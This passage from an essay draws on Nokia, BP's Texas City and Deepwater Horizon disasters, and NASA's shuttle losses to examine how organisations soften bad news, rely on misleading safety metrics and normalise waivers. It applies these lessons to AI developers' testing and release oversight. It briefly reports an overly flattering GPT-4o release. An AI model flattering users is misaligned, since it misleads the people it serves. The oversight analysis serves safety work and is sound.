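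Lamberg and colleagues face a similar problem, because they also relied on memories and had no access to Nokia's archives. A better test would compare the software units' progress reports with the dates the software was ready, both at Nokia and at a competitor such as Samsung. If Samsung's engineers were just as frightened and wrote equally optimistic reports, fear would explain much less of the difference between the companies.

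### Silence in other workplaces

Research in other workplaces makes Vuori and Huy's account more believable. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full time in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. The subjects they avoided most were the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent of the sample) and problems with how the organization worked (35 percent). Twenty-six of the 34 thought their colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to mention it.

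The sample was small and consisted of volunteers who knew the topic, so 85 percent is not an estimate for workers in general. Their reasons for staying silent are more informative. The most common was fear of being labeled something like "troublemaker", at 30 percent, followed by fear of damaging working relationships at 27.5 percent and the belief that speaking up would change nothing at 25 percent. Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, came fourth at 22.5 percent. A company that promises never to fire anyone for raising a concern addresses the fourth of these reasons, but its employees may still expect to stop being invited to meetings.

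Many people stay silent without any particular threat in mind. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies, first with interviews at a large corporation and then with surveys, on the beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a summary on the blog From the pages, lists the five they measured: the boss will take criticism of a practice personally, employees need solid data or a solution before they speak, they must not go over the boss's head, they must not embarrass the boss, and speaking up harms careers. The researchers found that these beliefs helped explain silence even after accounting for other known factors. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their observation that people sometimes hold back more because speaking feels improper than because they feel afraid. Glassenberg (2012),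 in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes such beliefs as internalized from dealing with authority over time, so a new and friendlier boss may not change them quickly.

The rule about solid data matters especially for rare disasters. An engineer who thinks a system has a small chance of failing badly usually has no proof, and by the time there is proof, the warning is of little use.

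Employees who expect to be penalized for a challenge are often right. Burris (2012) compared challenging voice, in which employees try to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive voice, in which they defend one. He ran two experiments and a field study, which covered 281 restaurants and used data from store managers and their supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Managers rated people who challenged more as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less, partly because they saw them as less loyal or more threatening. The experiments make it less likely that the challengers in the restaurants were rated lower just because they were worse at their jobs, since in an experiment the researcher controls how the employee speaks.

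People who speak up are not always penalized. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* notes that earlier research had found good as well as bad outcomes for them. Managers can also make silence less likely. Three studies described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* linked silence to feeling powerless, and IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that this effect was much weaker among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input. A good relationship is apparently not enough. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports that employees with strong relationships to their leaders did not raise more objections, and those leaders were not more receptive, though the researchers had expected both.

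### Why sincere concern is not enough

When reporting bad news can hurt people's careers, even a leader who wants to hear about danger may not learn how serious it is. Suppose an engineer believes that a safeguard has a 30 percent chance of failing, and she gives that figure to her manager. The manager reports it to a director, who reports to a vice president, who reports to the chief executive, and each of the three lowers the figure they heard by a third. The chief executive is then told that the risk is about 9 percent. If his threshold for stopping the launch is 10 percent, he lets it go ahead.

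Now suppose he grows more worried and decides to stop at 5 percent. That would be enough if his subordinates reported as before. But they know he will now halt a project on which hundreds of colleagues depend at a much lower estimate, so they have more reason to understate the risk. If each of the three now halves the estimate before passing it on, he hears less than 4 percent and launches anyway. Nokia's executives were in a similar position. Their alarm about the iPhone was real, and it made their staff less willing to admit delays.

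An executive cannot correct for softened reports by adding a margin to every one, because he does not know which ones people have softened. A report can be reassuring because the project is safe or because the team is afraid to report problems. Promotion makes this worse even where nobody is afraid. If executives prefer managers who say a thing can be done, as Nokia's did, they end up surrounded by optimists who sincerely believe their own forecasts.

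### What to look for at an AI developer

The same process at an AI developer would leave traces in its documents. The most direct evidence would be pairs of dated reports on tests of a model for dangerous abilities, one by the staff who ran the test and one by the managers who summarized the results for whoever approved the model's release. A single softened summary proves little, since executives need short versions and a manager may have good grounds to disagree with a tester. Doubts that disappeared at each level, release after release, would be much stronger evidence. Another sign would be managers saying for a year that a safeguard was a few weeks from completion.

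Personnel records could show whether the fear was justified, for example if staff who recommended delay later received lower ratings or smaller teams than similar colleagues whose tests found no problem. Ali and colleagues found that responsible AI workers who pressed a point took a personal risk, but did not establish whether executives heard a milder version as a result. An outside auditor could check this by confidentially asking testers how likely they think a serious failure is, then comparing their answers with what the board was told. Public disputes, such as the dismissals and resignations at OpenAI in 2026, are harder to interpret because the people involved did speak up. One would need to know whether their colleagues wrote more cautiously afterwards.

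It would count against this explanation if the records showed that executives received the testers' warning in full and released the model anyway. The cause would then lie in their priorities or in pressure from competitors, and a confidential reporting channel would do little to help. An AI developer may be less exposed to this problem than Nokia was if its leaders can read test results themselves and its staff can easily find work elsewhere.

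An AI lab may also be more exposed than Nokia was, because a false report about a safeguard can go unnoticed for longer. Vuori and Huy note that miscommunication on a navy ship or in an emergency ward does harm almost at once, while in a business a lie can go unnoticed for months. Nokia's customers discovered that the N97 did not work as soon as they used it. A weak safeguard against a rare kind of misuse can seem to work for years, during which nobody would have reason to question a report that it was sound.

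## BP's Texas City refinery: when the safety measure misses the danger

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. BP's executives had taken a falling rate of workplace injuries as evidence that the refinery was becoming safer, although they had also received blunt written warnings that it was not. The injury rate was accurate, unlike the false reports from frightened managers that Nokia's executives had planned around.

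The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that conducted 370 interviews for the report. At the agency's urging, BP also commissioned an outside review of safety at all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined how BP managed safety but was instructed not to assign blame for the accident. It is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker.

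### The explosion

Workers were restarting part of the refinery after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. The tower's gauge could measure only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the control room display showed about eight feet and falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

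The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves, which sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapor that exploded at 1:20 p.m. An idling pickup truck probably ignited it. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

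The operators made mistakes, but they had little help avoiding them. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's gauge, sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the central training staff had shrunk from 28 to eight. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. In 2002, BP engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which burns off escaping vapor, but BP chose a cheaper option.

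### Three years of warnings

The refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had cut maintenance spending sharply in the 1990s. After Amoco and BP merged in 1999, BP's chief executive told business units to cut cash costs by at least 25 percent. Texas City came close to that target, partly by reducing inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. The head of another BP refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full.

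In 2002 a new site director found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study reported more than 80 leaks of oil and gas in two years, warned of a possible major accident, and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. A follow-up study blamed the refinery's condition on a decade of spending cuts. Executives in London received the first study, but soon told refineries to curb spending because the refining business was in financial "crisis mode." Texas City started a repair program, but it mostly covered docks, storage tanks and utilities rather than the units that process fuel.

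Three accidents in 2004 killed three people and caused a $30 million fire. Late that year the site's leader hired consultants, who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. In January 2005 they reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts. In February the site's safety manager wrote, "we are on the verge of something bigger happening." A safety plan dated March 15 included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever."

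He accepted the consultants' findings, and when BP demanded another 25 percent cut for 2005, he argued against it and won back a little under half. But most of the site's response addressed workers' behavior rather than equipment problems such as faulty gauges and thinning pipes. Staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked in 2004, and managers promised to punish deliberate rule-breaking.

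The Texas City warnings are less open to hindsight bias than the memories of Nokia's managers, because they are in documents that predate the explosion, the people who wrote them asked for money, and at least one refinery leader under the same orders acted differently. But the warnings were less precise than they now appear. Accidents had killed 23 people at the site in the previous 30 years, or about one every 16 months, so the prediction of a death within 12 to 18 months roughly matched the past average. The Baker Panel also notes that a 2003 assessment of the site's 80 greatest risks left out the unit that exploded. People did not foresee which part of the badly maintained refinery would fail, but they did foresee that something would fail disastrously, and that was reason enough to spend more on repairs.

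### What an injury rate measures

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers falls, burns and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping flammable and poisonous substances inside the equipment. The standard US injury rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. The official rate excludes deaths. BP included them but counted each death the same as an injury.

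Explosions are so rare that in most years they add nothing to the injury rate. A refinery with a one in 20 chance of exploding each year and a refinery with a one in 2,000 chance will usually both report no explosion injuries, so their rates depend on how often people fall or strain their backs.

At Texas City, the injury rate improved while the equipment got worse. In July 2004 the site's managers told a visiting BP executive that the injury rate was the "best ever." But reported leaks and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Better reporting could explain some of the increase, but the equipment was also breaking down more often. In 2004 the site ranked 79th of 82 US refineries on the share of time its equipment was available to run. BP had the leak figures but did not use them to manage the site.

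BP also had reason to distrust injury rates. After three accidents in 2000 at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, British regulators had told the company that it needed to measure major hazards separately. Other oil companies also relied too heavily on injury rates, as did the US regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which concentrated its inspections on workplaces where those rates were high.

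BP rewarded people for lowering the injury rate, and executives relied on it as evidence of safety. Both practices did harm. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, senior refining executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had improved. They needed a different measure to judge the danger, and a better bonus plan would not have given them one.

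### Two tasks and one bonus

A well-known economic model from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explains the effect on rewards. In the model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. In the two-task case, the worker chooses efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂. The employer sees only *x* = *t*₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays *αx* + *β*, where *α* is the bonus rate and *β* a fixed salary. The worker weighs this pay against the burden of effort and the risk of an uncertain income. The model also assumes that people do some work without a bonus, and that time spent on one task can make time on the other more burdensome.

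Suppose a supervisor divides her week between preventing minor injuries, which BP measures, and checking equipment, which it does not. Out of professional pride, she values an hour of either at $12. Work also tires her, and she would give up $1 to avoid the next hour on a task for each hour she already spends on it, plus 50 cents for each hour she spends on the other. With no bonus, she spends eight hours on each, because avoiding the next hour is then worth $8 + $4 = $12 to her, as much as doing it.

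Now BP pays her $3 for each hour's worth of injury prevention. She raises injury prevention to 12 hours and cuts equipment checks to six. When the bonus rises to $6, she spends 16 hours on injuries and four on equipment. She now works 20 hours instead of her original 16, and the measured result has doubled. An employer who saw only that result would think the bonus was a success.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus can be zero. In their case, the worker cares only about total effort and the unmeasured task is essential. Any bonus would draw all effort, including what the worker would give voluntarily, to the measured task, so a fixed wage is better even if the employer can measure that task perfectly. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure: paying for it using whatever poor measure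 exists, or paying less for the work that competes with it. The 1991 paper adds a third, which is to give the two kinds of work to different people. At a refinery, inspectors on a fixed salary with no production or cost targets could check the equipment.

BP's bonus plan fits the theory, but its use of the injury rate was a smaller problem than its emphasis on cutting costs. Cost targets made up 50 percent of the bonus at Texas City and safety made up 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure. Postponing a repair lowered costs immediately, and the bonus formula didn't account for the added danger.

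There is also some direct evidence that the bonus formula affected what staff did. BP tracked the share of process safety tasks, such as fixing faults found in audits, that staff completed. That share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the site's process safety manager said it had fallen since BP removed it from the formula in 2003. Tight budgets may have contributed. Putting the measure back would have risked rewarding false records, since staff at Texas City already had a habit of ticking off safety steps they had not done.

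### The capability trap

The two-task model explains why people neglect maintenance, but not why the neglect can look successful for years. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT explained this in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). Equipment and skills wear out slowly, so an organization that stops maintaining them gets more output immediately and suffers the consequences later. By then it is short of time and money, which makes it harder to resume maintenance. They called this the capability trap.

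A hypothetical unit stops for 30 days of planned maintenance a year, loses another 10 to breakdowns, and runs for the remaining 325. A new manager halves the planned maintenance to 15 days. In the first year breakdowns stay at 10 days, so the unit runs for 340 and the cut looks like good management. Each further year of neglect adds 10 days of breakdowns, so the unit runs for 330 days, then 320, then 310. Over the four years it runs exactly as long as it would have under the old schedule, but it ends up in worse condition. If the manager restores full maintenance in the fifth year, breakdowns will not fall at once, so the unit may run for only 295 days and the remedy will look like a mistake at first.

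A manager who leaves after two years takes credit for 20 extra days of production, and a successor deals with the breakdowns. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Baker Panel's review. The consultants who surveyed the site in 2004 found that managers considered it more acceptable to save on equipment because someone else might be in charge when the consequences came.

The refinery's maintenance spending shows the later stages of the trap. Spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry comparison then showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries. The high spending may have reflected the cost of earlier cuts, but managers took it as a sign of inefficiency and set a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 percent.

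Repenning and Sterman also argued that managers in this position tend to blame their workers. Pressure on staff produces quick results, which makes the staff seem to have been slack, while the damage from skipped maintenance appears too late for anyone to connect it to the pressure. In 2001 Texas City's managers attributed 90 percent of injuries to unsafe acts. After the explosion, BP's own investigation again stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The operators had failed to follow them, but retraining those operators would have left the faulty gauge and the open stack in place.

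It is less clear how deliberate the underspending was. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had impaired safety at Texas City. The Baker Panel said it lacked the information to tell whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety work for budgetary reasons. The capability trap can occur without that intention, because each postponed repair can seem reasonable to the person who postpones it.

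### Deepwater Horizon

BP responded to the explosion with money and staff. By the end of 2005 it had reduced the number of overdue equipment inspections at Texas City from 1,788 to 133. Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* (2007) reported that when the Baker Panel published its findings, BP said it had already acted on many of them and would plan further measures. But in October 2009 OSHA proposed $87 million in new fines, mainly because OSHA said BP had not finished the repairs it had promised at Texas City. BP disputed this.

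On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP had leased the rig from Transocean. Executives from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work.

Holmström treats the spill as a likely case of the two-task problem. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Success in finding oil is easy to measure, but how strictly a crew follows safety rules is much harder to check. A short delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry almost no risk, so people under pressure are tempted to accept it. He calls this only one of the likely causes. Transocean and the contractor that cemented the well also made serious mistakes, and a blowout can happen even when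 a company's bonuses are sensible.

BP may have improved its refineries after Texas City without applying the lesson offshore, much as it had failed to apply Grangemouth's lesson in Texas. The Baker Panel's review covered five US refineries, and a different division drilled the well, so the disaster does not prove that BP learned nothing from Texas City. When an investigation covers only the part of a company where people died, the other parts are more likely to fail to apply the lesson.

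### Separate indicators for process safety

When the Baker Panel reported, the industry had no agreed measure of process safety. Both the panel and the Chemical Safety Board called for one, and in April 2010, the month of the Gulf disaster, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard, RP 754. It applies to refineries and petrochemical plants rather than drilling rigs, and it has four tiers of measures. Tier 1 counts the most serious leaks and other releases, and Tier 2 counts smaller ones. Tier 3 counts occasions when a safety system had to act or a process went outside its safe limits. Tier 4 tracks whether people are doing the work that prevents accidents, such as inspecting equipment on time.

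The lower tiers are useful because disasters are rare. A refinery may go 30 years without an explosion, but it will have many small leaks and relief valve openings in that time. If such a system had covered the tower at Texas City, its managers would have had a record of repeated overfilling long before March 2005.

Major accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether the standard has prevented any. Suppose the whole industry averaged one disaster every five years before the standard, and the standard halved the risk. We would then expect two disasters over the next 20 years instead of four. But even if the standard had no effect, there would be about a 24 percent chance of two or fewer. A fall in reported leaks would be quicker to detect, but companies report their own leaks, and a company that rewards low numbers gives its staff a reason to classify a leak as minor.

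The numbers can also be wrong without anyone being dishonest. The Baker Panel found that some BP refineries counted overdue pipe inspections by individual measuring point and others by whole piping system, so nobody could compare their totals. On three occasions BP gave the panel inconsistent figures for its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, where the maintenance database had miscounted.

A good indicator is also of little use if nobody acts on it. In 2005 BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, reported 99 leaks and other releases, more than five times as many as BP's Carson, Cherry Point or Whiting refineries. In September 2022 a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fire at Toledo that killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that fire to the Texas City accident. The leak count was 17 years old when the fire happened, too old to be a useful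 predictor, but new indicators had not been enough to prevent another fatal release at a refinery with a known problem.

### Which numbers would an AI developer watch?

An AI developer can repeat BP's mistake by relying on a figure that, like BP's injury rate, is accurate but misses the most serious danger. Suppose a company's filters block 99.9 percent of a million forbidden requests, and 20 of those requests seek help with a biological weapon. Failing on all 20 would lower the overall rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, because the rate mostly measures how well the filters handle common, less dangerous requests. User ratings can mislead in a similar way, as when OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after favorable test results.

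Executives can check a safety number by asking how much it would change if the risk of severe harm doubled. If it would hardly change, they should not use it to decide whether a model is safe to release, even if it is useful for other purposes. Closer equivalents to a refinery's leaks would be cases in which a model got past one safeguard and a second stopped it, or in which a tester obtained part of a dangerous procedure. The equivalent of overdue inspections would be safeguards that nobody had tested since the last major change to the model, or serious alerts that staff had not reviewed in time.

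Outsiders could also ask what determines the bonuses of the people who approve releases. If revenue and launch dates determine most of the bonus, then under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, adding a small reward for a high blocking rate will improve that rate but do little for the safeguards against rare attacks. Giving the testing to people whose pay does not depend on the launch might do more good.

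AI developers have a harder measurement problem than BP had. Refinery engineers know from long experience that leaks come before fires, so they can use leak counts with some confidence as a measure of fire risk. Nobody has comparable experience with severe harm from AI models, so a developer that counts small failures cannot yet be sure they are the kind that lead to large ones.

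## NASA's shuttle losses: when a safety rule is waived again and again

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Engineers had warned about the joints since 1977, and in July 1985 NASA formally barred launches until it dealt with a closely related fault. The manager in charge waived this rule for every flight. Unlike BP's executives, who had relied on a number that didn't reflect the danger of an explosion, NASA's managers had measurements of the damage to the joints, but over several years they came to treat it as normal.

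The main source is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Former secretary of state William Rogers led the inquiry.

### How the damage became acceptable

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments that the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup, and putty was meant to keep hot gas away from both. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, which meant the backup ring might not seal. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable." He drafted two memos to a superior, one warning of "catastrophic failure," and investigators found no reply to either.

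NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive a single failure. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, so the joint broke the rule. Headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers later said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in November 1981, eroding the rubber by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the review before the next flight. After gas eroded two more rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. Headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." The design had allowed no erosion, but NASA now accepted it with a margin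 of about 5 percent between the estimated maximum and the amount cut from the test ring.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its rings at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Gas got past the first ring in two joints between segments and turned the grease behind it black. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." It wrote in its 18-page analysis that cold made such leaks more likely, but the one-page version that reached headquarters left out temperature. Thiokol's engineers then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back as the gap beside it widens. At 100°F the ring kept touching the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

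### A constraint that never stopped a launch

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a booster that had flown in April. The first rubber ring in the joint with the nozzle had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint." Under Marshall's policy, this barred launches until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to think it would not happen on the coming flight.

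Mulloy waived the constraint for the next six flights and then for Challenger's. He told the commission that a constraint meant he had to "address" the latest data before each launch, and Rogers asked whether that meant "think about it." Rogers understood a constraint to mean that launches had to stop, while Mulloy thought it only required discussing the problem before each one. Similar disagreements have arisen over AI developers' safety frameworks.

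Mulloy did have a technical reason. Marshall and Thiokol believed that the ring had been faulty from the start and that putty had hidden the fault during a low-pressure leak test, so they raised the test pressure. Both knew, however, that higher pressure blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. After the change, 88 percent of flights had damage at a nozzle joint, up from 56 percent at the previous pressure. The constraint also did not clearly cover the joints between segments, one of which failed on Challenger. Yet Thiokol thought a leak there was more dangerous than one at a nozzle joint, because the second ring was less likely to hold.

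The two senior shuttle officials above Marshall, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, did not know about the constraint or its waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to Aldrich's level. But in August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed officials at headquarters on every known case of damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

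In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more, and its staff marked this one closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but because of it the constraint did not come up in the final review, and there was no record of the last waiver.

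### The night before

On January 27 Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight, and they arranged a call with Marshall's managers for that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of its seal experts, explained that a cold ring would be stiff and slow to seal, more like a brick than a sponge pushed into a crack. Someone asked him to quantify the danger, and he said he could not.

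George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He later accepted that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until, as Boisjoly recalled, it was clear that nobody was listening. The senior executive in the room then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided that Thiokol would recommend launching.

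Moore and Aldrich never heard about the argument. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich later that night about the ships that would recover the boosters but didn't mention the seals, which he considered a matter for his own level of management. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the conference.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the reversal until days later. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses, so Boisjoly's doubts were enough to stop a launch only if NASA required proof that it was safe.

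The evidence was stronger than anyone on the call realized. The managers had compared only flights with damaged rings, and those included leaks at both 53°F and 75°F. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300 (35 of 10,626 possible combinations). The right comparison is easier to pick after an accident, but the engineers had already named temperature as their concern. Even this result would not have proved that a joint would fail at 31°F, the estimated temperature at Challenger's launch.

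### Were the managers following the rules?

Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) looking for misconduct. She defined misconduct as breaking rules, so she examined the violations the commission had listed, as she explains in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that NASA's own procedures allowed most of what had looked like violations. A waiver, for instance, was an official procedure with forms, analysis and signatures.

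Vaughan found the same sequence repeating over several years. A test or flight produced a sign of danger, and someone formally acknowledged it. Engineers studied the damage and found a reason to think the joint would still hold. Managers signed a document accepting the risk, and the shuttle flew and came back. The accepted damage then became the baseline for judging the next case, so engineers asked whether new erosion fell within past experience and stopped asking why a ring that should never erode was eroding. In this process, known as the normalization of deviance, nobody had to decide to lower the standard, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

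Boisjoly's testimony supports her. He told the commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions because tests suggested that the second ring would seal in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. On January 27 he objected to launching outside the range of temperatures NASA had experience with. By then he had come to accept flights with some seal damage, although he had warned his superiors in July 1985 that a failure could kill the crew.

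Critics of this account put more weight on schedule pressure, to which the commission devoted a chapter. NASA launched five shuttles in 1984 and nine in 1985. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer," and Boisjoly had warned six months earlier that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor. On this view, the managers knew they were trading safety for the launch date. Vaughan did not deny the pressure, but she argued that it had become part of ordinary routine and even of what counted as a good technical argument, so managers did not feel they were choosing between schedule and safety.

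Each side has trouble explaining one fact. Marshall broke a written rule by not reporting the launch constraint, so the managers were not simply following procedure. But managers who knew the odds and cared only about the schedule would have waited for a warmer day, since an accident would delay the program far longer; this one grounded the shuttles for 32 months. Most likely, the managers believed the launch was safe, and pressure made them readier to accept arguments for launching than arguments against it. If so, punishing them would deter few of their successors, who would also believe they were not being reckless.

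### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, examined NASA's beliefs about the risk in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that great care might bring it a little below 1 in 100.

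The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines, the manufacturer's engineers, who had a product to defend, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. Engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and NASA's management estimated 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the whole program, or about 1 in 68, so the working engineers were close and the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

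The shuttle's early record could not have settled the argument. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA still had a 79 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. Feynman compared relying on that record to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the second. He also rejected the managers' claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the point of failure. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because its beams should not crack.

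He found the same drift in the main engines, where turbine blades had begun to crack. US aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA's engine program came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition none had ever failed.

### Why near-misses reassure people

A flight that returns with a burned seal is a near-miss, a success that depended partly on luck. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed. According to a summary in *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought the near-miss manager deserved promotion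 more than one who had made the same decisions and failed. A manager in an organization that judges people this way learns that a risky decision brings no penalty as long as it turns out well.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's further experiments, students operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to risk damaging its wheels. All of them received the same information about failures, but those who also read a paragraph about near-misses chose the riskier option more often. The near-misses made the danger feel smaller to them without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds. Giving managers a better estimate may therefore not be enough, since they can accept the number and still feel safe.

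These were exercises in which nobody could die, so they cannot show how strong the effect is in a real launch decision. Taking comfort from a success can also be sensible if it shows that a system is sturdier than people thought. The damaged O-rings instead showed that engineers did not understand the joint. People's response to a near-miss also seems to depend on how they describe it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risk after a near-miss they see as a disaster that did not occur, and are more careful after one they see as a disaster that almost happened.

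### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint after 1986, and its human spaceflight program regained a focus on safety "for a number of years" (NASA, 2013). On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that several causes of the Challenger accident had returned. The shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, but it had lost foam on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The foam that hit Columbia came from a fitting that had shed foam on at least six earlier flights. On one of them, in October 2002, the foam struck a booster. Managers declined to classify that strike as an anomaly, and the deadline they set for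 studying it fell after Columbia's launch. By then they regarded foam mainly as a maintenance problem, because it had always meant repairing tiles between flights.

Engineers asked three times for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The board observed that engineers had again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Managers were also under pressure to finish part of the International Space Station by February 2004. Waivers had accumulated for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

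Managers were also receiving fewer warnings. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research that found NASA staff recorded more near-misses when leaders visibly supported safety, and that Columbia flew when reporting was low.

### Who may grant a waiver

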